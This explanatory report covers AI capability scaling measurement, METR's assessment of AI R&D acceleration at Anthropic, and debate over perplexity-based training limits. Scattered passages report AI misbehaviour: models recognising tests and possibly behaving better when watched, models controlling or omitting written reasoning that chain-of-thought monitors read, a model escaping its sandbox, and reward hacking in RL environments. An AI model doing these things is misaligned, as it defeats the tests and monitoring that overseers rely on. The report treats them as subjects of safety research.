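In Gemma 2, both measures fall as model size increases. In Qwen 2.5, neither follows a steady trend, and the two do not move together. Manek argues that the earlier study missed such patterns because it had only one or two sizes in most families, though it included five sizes of Gemma 3. It also left out Qwen models, citing signs that their training data included benchmark data. Manek checked and found no evidence that Qwen had memorised the test he used.

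Neither study shows how much recognising a test changes a model's capability score. A probe can find information that the model never uses, and a model that recognises a test may still answer normally. A developer therefore can't assume that the resulting gap between test scores and performance in real use grows with scale or stays constant.

The cues models use to recognize a test may also change with size. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, report that smaller models rely on a prompt's format, while larger ones often reason about its context. If so, removing exam-like formatting would disguise a test better from small models than from large ones, and the gap between performance on the reformatted test and in real use could widen with scale. But the models in their study are all far smaller than frontier models, and GPT-5.2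 does not fit the pattern neatly. When it classified transcripts, its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

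## Reading scaling trends from released models

Developers and outside researchers who cannot train enough models of their own can look for a trend among models that others have already trained. These models reach much larger scales than a pilot ladder, and many have been post-trained. But nobody trained them as an experiment, so they differ in data, architecture and age as well as in compute.

### A shared scale of capability

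An ordinary scaling law covers one model family, which usually has only three to five sizes. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) proposed a way to combine data from many families. They assume that all language models share a few underlying capabilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into those capabilities.

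"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" analyzes the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. It uses principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination, roughly an overall average, explains nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explain about 97%. The second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflects programming.

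Next they related each capability score S to training compute C within a family f:

S = θ_f log C + ν_f

The constants θ_f and ν_f describe the family's efficiency. For the overall capability, a straight line fitted well (R² above 0.9) in each family with a consistent recipe. The last step uses S to predict accuracy A on a different task:

ln(A / (1 − A)) = βS + α

β and α are the same for every model family. With several capabilities, βS becomes a weighted sum. Ruan and colleagues write the formula for errors instead of accuracy, which only reverses the signs.

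Suppose S equals log₁₀(C/10²¹) in family P and is 0.5 higher at any given compute in family Q, with β = 1.5 and α = −3.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | S | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, small | 10²¹ | 0 | 5% |
| P, medium | 10²² | 1.0 | 18% |
| Q, medium | 10²² | 1.5 | 32% |
| P, large | 10²⁴ | 3.0 | 82% |

The two medium models used the same compute but differ by 14 points, and family P would need about 3.2 times as much compute to reach the higher score. The two families follow different curves when plotted against compute but the same curve when plotted against S, so a researcher can use all the models to fit that shared curve.

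Ruan and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. Using only models weaker than Llama 2 7B, they predicted how several supposedly emergent abilities would develop, and found that these abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve. From the same weak models, they predicted the gains larger models would get from chain-of-thought prompting and from sampling several answers and taking the most common one. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent that carries out tasks over many steps. They published their fitted formulas in advance so they could check them on future models.

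The GPT-4 prediction is impressive, but it used GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks to find its S. It therefore predicted performance on one set of tasks from performance on another, and could not have been made before training. A developer planning a new model has no such scores and would have to estimate θ_f and ν_f from a scale ladder. These constants change when the developer changes the data or architecture, so observational laws can't rank untried recipes. They are more useful after a ladder has given a forecast of S, because the shared curve can turn that forecast into expected performance on agent tasks that the small models cannot do. They also require little evaluation, since Ruan and colleagues could reproduce many of their findings with only 10 to 20 models.

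### What a given budget can attain

Zhang and colleagues kept compute on the horizontal axis but predicted near-best scores instead of average ones. Their method, prescriptive scaling, fits an S-shaped curve for each of six benchmarks. At any given pretraining compute, the curve should lie above the scores of 98% of post-trained models. They chose 98% rather than the maximum because outliers are common.

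The fitting procedure weights a model's distance from the curve by 0.98 if the model is above it and by 0.02 if it is below, so only about 2% of models end up above the curve. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the attainable accuracy is about 0.83 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 0.42 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

To test whether the curves hold over time, the team divided models from a public leaderboard into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others each covering three months. They fitted the curve on one period and tested it on the next. On four benchmarks (BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, a reasoning test), the share of new models below the old curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On the hardest level of MATH, more new models than intended scored above the curve, especially in the earliest comparison. The same happened to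 a lesser degree on IFEval.

A coverage error of two percentage points is small, but it could still mean that 4% of new models beat the curve when only 2% should. Accounting for compute also helped less than one might expect, reducing the average calibration error from 3.6% with a flat line to 2.2% with the S-shaped curve.

Attainable mathematics scores probably drifted upward because the horizontal axis leaves out post-training. Base models scored close to the attainable limit on knowledge tests but far below it on mathematics and instruction following, so better post-training has the most room to raise scores in those two areas. A developer who uses an old curve to estimate the attainable mathematics score will tend to aim too low.

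These tests also extended only one period ahead, and only to amounts of compute that both periods covered. They support using the curve as a target for a model of familiar size, but provide no direct evidence about a run ten times larger than any in the data.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks last only a few years before the best models get nearly everything right, which makes long trends hard to draw. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. As hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places models and benchmarks on the same scale. A standard formula is

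expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(M − D)))

where M is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer program chooses all the values of M, D and s together to match the known scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests.

With s = 1, a model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73%, and a model five units above scores 99.3%. A sixth unit adds 0.4 points, less than the noise on most tests. If a model is that far above every benchmark in the index, its index score is little more than a lower limit, and Epoch has to add harder tests to distinguish it from its successor. The index score can also hide uneven progress, since two models with the same M may differ in programming or medicine, just as two models with the same loss may differ in mathematics.

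### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon uses human working time as the common scale. To estimate it, researchers fit a curve to a model's success rate:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(b·log₂(t/H)))

Here t is the time skilled people take on the task, b is the steepness, and H is the 50% horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes models that almost always succeeded on tasks under 4 minutes but rarely on tasks over about 4 hours. In the accompanying paper, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at around 50 minutes and found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

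A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would fail about half of one-hour tasks, so it cannot reliably do an hour's work. With b = 0.6, it would complete 14% of eight-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon would be only 12 minutes. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objects to a larger misreading, that the trend confirms that AI able to replace most workers will arrive within five years. The essay also points out that the method assumes tasks that take people longer are harder.

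The horizon becomes uncertain when models start to succeed on the longest tasks. Suppose the longest tasks in a set are ten that take 16 hours each, and a model completes six of them. With b fixed at 0.6, its horizon is about 26 hours. One more success would raise the estimate to 43 hours. Longer tasks would fix this, but foxphilip notes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that they are increasingly expensive to build and validate, and that a horizon of 12 hours was already close to the most METR could measure. The scoring of cheating, which changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol so much, adds to the problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 update on public models, that AI R&D-relevant capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

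### Whether the scales have a unit

One objection to both measures is that their scales have no natural unit. Adding 10 to every M and D leaves the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling every M and D while halving every s. The zero point and the size of a point are therefore conventions. A researcher could even stretch the upper part of the scale and fit the same scores equally well by adjusting the formula that links capability to scores. This makes it unclear what it means for progress to be twice as fast.

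The objection also applies to the time horizon, even though hours are a natural unit. Suppose the horizon grows from 1 hour to 4 hours over two years and then to 8 hours in the third.

| Period | Gain in hours per year | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 1.5 | 1 |
| Third year | 4.0 | 1 |

Progress became 2.7 times as fast when measured in hours, but it did not speed up when measured in doublings of task length. METR counts doublings, which is sensible if each one is about equally hard to achieve, but the measurements don't guarantee that.

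The objection is weaker against some comparisons than others. Changing a scale's zero point or unit doesn't change the ratio of two growth rates, but stretching the scale unevenly can. A time lag doesn't change even then, because if a public model matches an internal model's score seven months later, the lag is seven months on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. Capability gains can also be measured in compute, because Ruan's straight lines mean that, within one model family, a given gain always requires the same multiple of compute.

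A trend is also more credible when it appears on several scales, because a distortion in one scale could not produce the same trend on the others. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted competing curves to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models.

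### Why released models can mislead

A more practical problem with trends against compute is that when outsiders have to estimate the compute, random errors in their estimates flatten the fitted line. If the true values have a standard deviation of a factor of ten across models, and the estimates are typically off by a factor of about three, the line will be about 20% too shallow. An error that grows over time can bias the slope in either direction. Ruan and colleagues avoid the problem for models like GPT-4 by leaving out the compute step, but their result then doesn't relate performance to the size of a training run.

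Companies also choose which models the public sees. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Public data therefore lag behind the frontier and leave out disappointing runs. Suppose the scores of runs at a given scale have a standard deviation of 2 points. A company that trains four models and releases the best will, on average, publish a score about 2 points above that of the average run. If it can afford only one run at the next scale, the published trend will understate the true improvement by about 2 points on average.

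Leaked test items can distort a trend too. Suppose two models have true scores of 30 and 70. If both have memorized 20% of the answers, their scores rise to 44 and 76, and the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 32. If only the newer, stronger model has memorized them, the gap grows to 46. Leakage is not always a serious problem, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence that it had inflated frontier models' scores on the 2025 AIME competition.

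A model can also gain an advantage without seeing any test items if its developer trains it on many multiple-choice questions or school mathematics problems like those in a benchmark. This is legitimate and may benefit users, but it makes models with different preparation hard to compare. Newer models have probably had more of this training, so the resulting difference in scores can look like progress in turning compute into capability.

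### Giving every model the same practice

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proposes to remedy this by fine-tuning every model on the same examples of the task before comparing them. A model already trained on the task gains little from the extra examples, while one that wasn't catches up. The three models in the following example used equal compute.

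| Model | Score before | Score after the same fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Older model A | 40 | 60 |
| Newer model B | 52 | 61 |
| Newer model C | 48 | 66 |

B's lead over A almost disappears, so nearly all of it came from practice. C moves ahead of B, and its 6-point lead over A may reflect a better base model. In the actual study, newer models clearly outperformed older ones on MMLU and GSM8K when trained with the same compute, but the advantage largely disappeared after fine-tuning. Abilities that had appeared to jump with scale also improved more smoothly.

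Fine-tuning models before comparing them suits a developer who plans to fine-tune its models, because it compares them in the form the developer will use. But it requires access to a model's parameters, or at least to a fine-tuning service, which rules out many of the strongest models. Suitable training examples are also harder to find for a week-long research task than for a multiple-choice test. And someone who wants to know how well a model works as released needs its score before fine-tuning.

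### An inside view of Anthropic

METR had a rare chance to examine some of these problems from inside a company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reviewed benchmark scores of unreleased models, figures on training compute, records of algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews.

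The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. According to hugobowne, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and few scores link the internal and public parts, so its values cannot be compared with Epoch's. To detect acceleration, researchers fit one straight line to scores before a certain date and another to scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first.

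METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, one year of recent progress would equal about 23 months of earlier progress, with a range of 18 to 34 months.

| Basis of the estimate | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 |
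| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without those models | 1.7 |
| Alternative choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

The 1.7 figure comes from Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR attributes the difference to the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives results from alternative analyses and for all developers.

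### What the unreleased models change

The unreleased models matter more than the small change from 1.7 to 1.9 suggests. They make it much harder to defend describing the data as a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos model, with the same growth rate before and after. Thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this description would be possible with public models alone.

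Forecasts depend on whether an index has made a one-time jump or started growing faster. Suppose an index had been rising by 10 points a year. If it then jumped by 9 points and continued at the old rate, it would be 19 points higher after one year and 29 after two. If its growth rate instead rose to 19 points a year, it would also be 19 points higher after one year, but 38 after two. An outsider who sees only the first year's gain cannot tell which forecast to use.

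However, the new evidence covers a short period. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, Models 2, 3 and 4, that finished training between July and October 2026. The index may also underrate such models. Discussing *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on AECI, about a month of progress, although it did much better on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers. He suspects that Anthropic left out some general skills because it built the model for internal use.

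Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. Anthropic's index may have understated the company's earlier progress, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Giving every model the same practice through fine-tuning could help test the second explanation, but nobody outside the companies can do this for all the models involved.

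### Compute, causes and caveats

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Outsiders could hardly have established this, since they do not know how much compute Anthropic uses. Growing compute could still have contributed to the gains. Suppose an index rises by 10 points a year, 5 from growing compute and 5 from better methods. If the annual rise then doubles to 20 points while compute still contributes 5, the contribution of better methods has tripled to 15. A developer who extended the old relation between compute and capability would have underestimated the new models' scores.

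METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but considers this very uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

The index mostly covers tasks that a program or another model can grade, so the acceleration may be smaller on work with vaguer goals. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, describe METR's other worry, that the earlier rate was misleadingly low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. For example, if an index recently rose by 19 points a year, an earlier rate of 10 gives a ratio of 1.9, while an earlier rate of 12 gives 1.6. METR may also have underestimated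 the change, because some growth rates had risen again recently and AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than models' real-world effects.

Readers cannot weigh most of this evidence themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of what METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. Much of that material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up.

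Inside access is valuable because Anthropic's public and private accounts can differ. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

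## Using measured trends to limit or pause training

A threshold such as Anthropic's early warning level ties an action to a measurement. The action can range from running more tests to stopping a training run. A company that stops a run loses time to its competitors, so it has a reason to dispute or influence the measurement.

### What a limit needs from a measurement

A developer can stay within a limit only if it knows the measured value before the run exceeds the limit. It can calculate training compute before starting, and it can track loss throughout pretraining and forecast the final loss from a series of smaller training runs. Benchmark scores come later, because a benchmark may not measure a model's capability well before fine-tuning. The Frontier Model Forum describes perplexity on scientific or technical text as a way to track capability during training, before ordinary benchmarks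 are informative.

The value also needs a known link to risk, or nobody can explain why the limit should be at one level rather than another. If several companies share the limit, the value has to mean the same thing in each of them. It must also remain informative once companies want to influence it, because a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target (Goodhart's law).

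Training compute is easy to compare and can be known early, but its link to capability is weakening. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year were trained with less compute than this, often much less, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

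Better training methods lower the loss without more compute, so a limit on loss would cover progress that a limit on compute would not. According to thezvi, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus gave this, in a personal capacity, as a reason to prefer perplexity to compute alone.

### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed in the OpenAI essay that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone, and further limits would follow. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

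Pachocki worries mainly that AI will speed up research on pretraining. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results. He thinks a similar change could reach deep learning research as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up. He prefers loss to measures of how many researchers AI has replaced because loss is informative whether people or machines make the improvements. He attributes the steep fall in OpenAI's loss during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

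The next table gives the values he associates with particular abilities. The third column converts each value to the geometric mean probability that the model assigns to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the right token | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
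| Model given open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematical results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | New abilities, not yet known |

机器之心 reports that OpenAI's plot shows GPT-6.2 Astra at a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased model from November at 0.732. How soon OpenAI reaches the next window depends on which part of the curve one extends. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the plot, leaving out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the faster rate, loss would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. At the slower rate, it would reach those levels in about 17 and 28 months.

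Loss forecasts are probably accurate enough for such a limit when the scale ladder is well made. At a loss of 0.70, a 1% error is 0.007, about a third of the width of the window. An 8% error, typical of the tiny pilot models described earlier, would be 0.056, which would make the forecast useless.

The link to risk is much weaker. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which values. He doesn't know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for it. This uncertainty is a good reason for caution, but not for setting the limit at 0.70 in particular. If a dangerous ability appears at 0.72, a limit of 0.70 comes too late, and if it appears at 0.60, the limit stops training much earlier than necessary.

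An older forum debate, *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, was about the same problem. One participant estimated that ordinary progress would have reached GPT-3's level in another year or two, so they found the model less impressive than others did. The reply was that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard test text. Pachocki describes GPT-3's advance as the ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt.

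The proposal is also unfinished. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that Reuters found he had not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

### Loss and capability in the published record

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and praised Pachocki for sharing OpenAI's. He considers loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but a poor basis for a limit, mainly because loss does not depend on RL.

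The figures below, from 机器之心's account of the post, compare loss with AECI, Anthropic's capability index. Each company measures loss on its own text, so the losses in the second column are comparable only between models from the same company.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
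| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index. The index also doesn't rise by a consistent amount for a given drop in loss. It rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 while loss fell by 0.002, and by about 27 points from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra while loss fell by 0.141.

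The two measures also sped up at different times. Epoch AI places the acceleration in capabilities around the arrival of reasoning models, when companies were using more RL and more inference compute. OpenAI's loss was almost flat then. METR pointed out in its analysis of the loss data that when the loss began to fall about seven times faster in 2026, capability scores did not accelerate to the same degree.

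Loss does much better as a guide within 2026. These are the Anthropic models from June onwards with both values.

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

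Loss puts 20 of the 21 pairs in the same order as the index. In the remaining pair, the August model has a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but also a lower score. Among the four OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss correctly orders only three of the five pairs whose losses differ.

The 20 out of 21 result is weaker evidence than it looks, since almost any quantity that improved steadily during 2026 would do well on this test. thezvi raises the same doubt about OpenAI's mathematics results, which arrived while everything else was improving too. Still, the contrast fits the earlier chess experiments, where pretraining loss predicted the result of RL well among models with the same fine-tuning. A company could probably use loss to forecast capability while its post-training stays much the same. The forecast would fail when a new post-training method arrives, which is also when a safety limit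 is most likely to matter.

### Comparing companies

Loss per token depends on how much text each token holds. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models both have a loss of 0.20 units per byte on a text. If the first company's tokens average four bytes and the second's average three, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.60. A limit that stops training when loss per token falls below 0.70 would stop the second company but not the first, although their models are equally good.

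Several OpenAI employees quickly replied that the essay was not a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers was easy. Davidmanheim accepts that the wording allows for this, but thinks a company acting in good faith should not leave its competitors to explain why a rule needs correcting to be fair.

In the most practical reply, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model had scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, about the level of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer and had OpenAI's permission to use the text. Suleyman called this a special case and expects other companies to need different test sets and bits-per-byte, which removes the effect of token length.

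Choosing the text is harder than converting the units. OpenAI measures loss on a fixed snapshot of company code, and a company that trains on more code will improve on that snapshot faster than one that trains on more medical text. Pachocki admits that predicting code well was a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Anthropic's latest figure of 0.225 can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.732, because the companies use different data and units. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

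### Whether OpenAI's curve is real

Some critics doubt even the shape of the trend. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the new tokenizer it introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens hold 5% more text, a model that compresses exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss per token of about 0.956 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement of about 0.05, most of it hidden by the change of tokenizer. This could explain some of the flat stretch, but not the identical values for GPT-4o and o1 if both use the new tokenizer.

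The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A small test set mainly adds noise. If the difference between two models' losses has a standard deviation of 0.5 per token, 10,000 independent tokens give a standard error of 0.005. That is large enough to obscure the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but the fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra is 28 times the standard error. A bias would be more serious, for example if later models had trained on much more text resembling OpenAI's code.

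Anthropic's curve is a partial check, since it comes from a different company and different data. Its loss fell by 0.034 in the 23 months from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and by 0.025 in the seven months from April to November 2026, a rate about 2.4 times as high. If only released models are counted, the later fall is 0.013, barely faster than before. Anthropic's curve therefore gives some support for an acceleration, but not for one as sharp as OpenAI's.

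Another difficulty is that the floor of the loss is unknown. Pachocki expects apparent progress to slow near the floor while each small gain comes to represent a larger leap in intelligence. With a scaling exponent of 0.15, chosen for illustration, reducing the loss from 0.761 to 0.70 requires about 6 times as much compute if the floor is 0.50 and about 200 times as much if it is 0.65. Equal reductions in loss therefore become harder near the floor, and a series of limits 0.05 apart could become far too widely spaced.

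### What companies might do under a limit

A company can easily keep its loss above a limit. Kaplan lists changing how the learning rate decays at the end of training, adding other objectives, and letting the format of the test text drift from that of the training data. These changes can raise the measured loss without weakening the model after RL. Suppose a run's loss is 0.72 before the final decay and would reach 0.69 after it. Under a limit of 0.70, the company could skip the decay, report 0.72 and make up the difference in RL.

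A company could let its model's loss get worse with almost no commercial harm, because customers don't pay for low loss. To look weaker on a capability index, it would have to sell a worse product or misreport its results, which an auditor could catch more easily. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman likewise expected that raising perplexity would be easy and would do only trivial harm to useful abilities. Davidmanheim agreed that sabotage would be simple, but thought most other plausible measures would be even easier to game.

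A company normally benefits if test text leaks into its training data, because its score improves. If the company had to stop training once its model's loss on that text fell to a set limit, a leak would bring it closer to having to stop, so it would have good reason to keep the text out.

Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with very intensive RL. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a scoring flaw in one can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the task. Larger base models seem to respond better to alignment training. In Anthropic's automated audit of four models from the same round of post-training, the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary,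 partly because Fable 5.2 also scored highest on recognising tests, so it may have behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested.

OpenAI worries about the opposite danger. As loss falls, models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a chain-of-thought monitor to read. Kaplan concedes this, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. He answers that the monitoring models can improve too. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he expects them to help catch specific misconduct such as sandbox escapes and tampering with evaluations. Neither company has shown how these two effects balance, so whether to limit pretraining more tightly than RL, or the reverse, remains open.

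Stein-Perlman also objects to any limit on finished models because research continues while the limit holds, so better methods accumulate. At the recent rate of 0.156 a year, six months of research would allow a drop of about 0.08. A company held at 0.70 could go straight to 0.62 when the limit ended, skipping the intermediate models that might have served as a warning. He would rather cap compute or delay the use of new models.

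Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This combination covers RL, but some of the evidence is available only after the developer has trained the model.

### Triggers for testing

Safety policies often use measured trends more modestly, to decide when to test. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run, and at least every three months. Effective compute is roughly the compute that a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. Anthropic planned to estimate it from trends in measures such as loss. With Hoffmann's constants, a fourfold increase lowers the reducible loss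 by about 19%, so this trigger was close to a loss threshold. The three-month rule covered improvements from fine-tuning and tools, which pretraining loss does not reflect. A revision in October 2024 kept the factor of four but lengthened the interval to six months.

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers more freedom to choose what triggers lighter evaluations. They can define these trigger points by training compute, stage of development or inference compute, among other things.

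A trigger can tolerate much larger errors than a limit because a false alarm only leads to some extra testing, whereas a mistaken stop may delay the developer by months. Frontier Model Forum describes how this testing can become more demanding in stages. A developer first compares the new model with an earlier one that it has already judged safe. If the comparison is inconclusive, the developer tests whether the model removes a specific obstacle to serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills. The most demanding assessment simulates much of the threat, for instance by giving some novices access to the model and comparing their success with that of novices without it. A rough trend is enough to start this process because the later tests provide the evidence for a decision.

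Developers can also present their evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough under stated conditions. Pachocki wants shared norms for checking such arguments by the time companies first use models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range. A safety case for starting a training run is harder to make than one for releasing a finished model, because nobody can test the model yet. The developer has to rely on a capability forecast, with the errors described above, or argue that its security and monitoring would hold even if the model turned out stronger than expected. The second argument depends less on the trend but needs good evidence about the safeguards.

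### What prompted the pauses of 2026

The main training pauses of 2026 had more to do with safeguards than with capability trends. OpenAI paused training in August after a model escaped its sandbox. The company's public reasons for the pause did not include a forecast that the next run would cross a capability threshold, though the smaller runs it carried out during the pause could inform the decision to resume.

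On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already disclosed, in its stock-market prospectus of 26 October, a delay of more than a month. The company told investors that the delay was to protect the weights from theft.

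Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety, security and alignment work are exempt. He wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, because AI may soon be able to build its own successor. His argument relies on a general forecast of capability, and the waiting period would apply to each new frontier model regardless of its loss.

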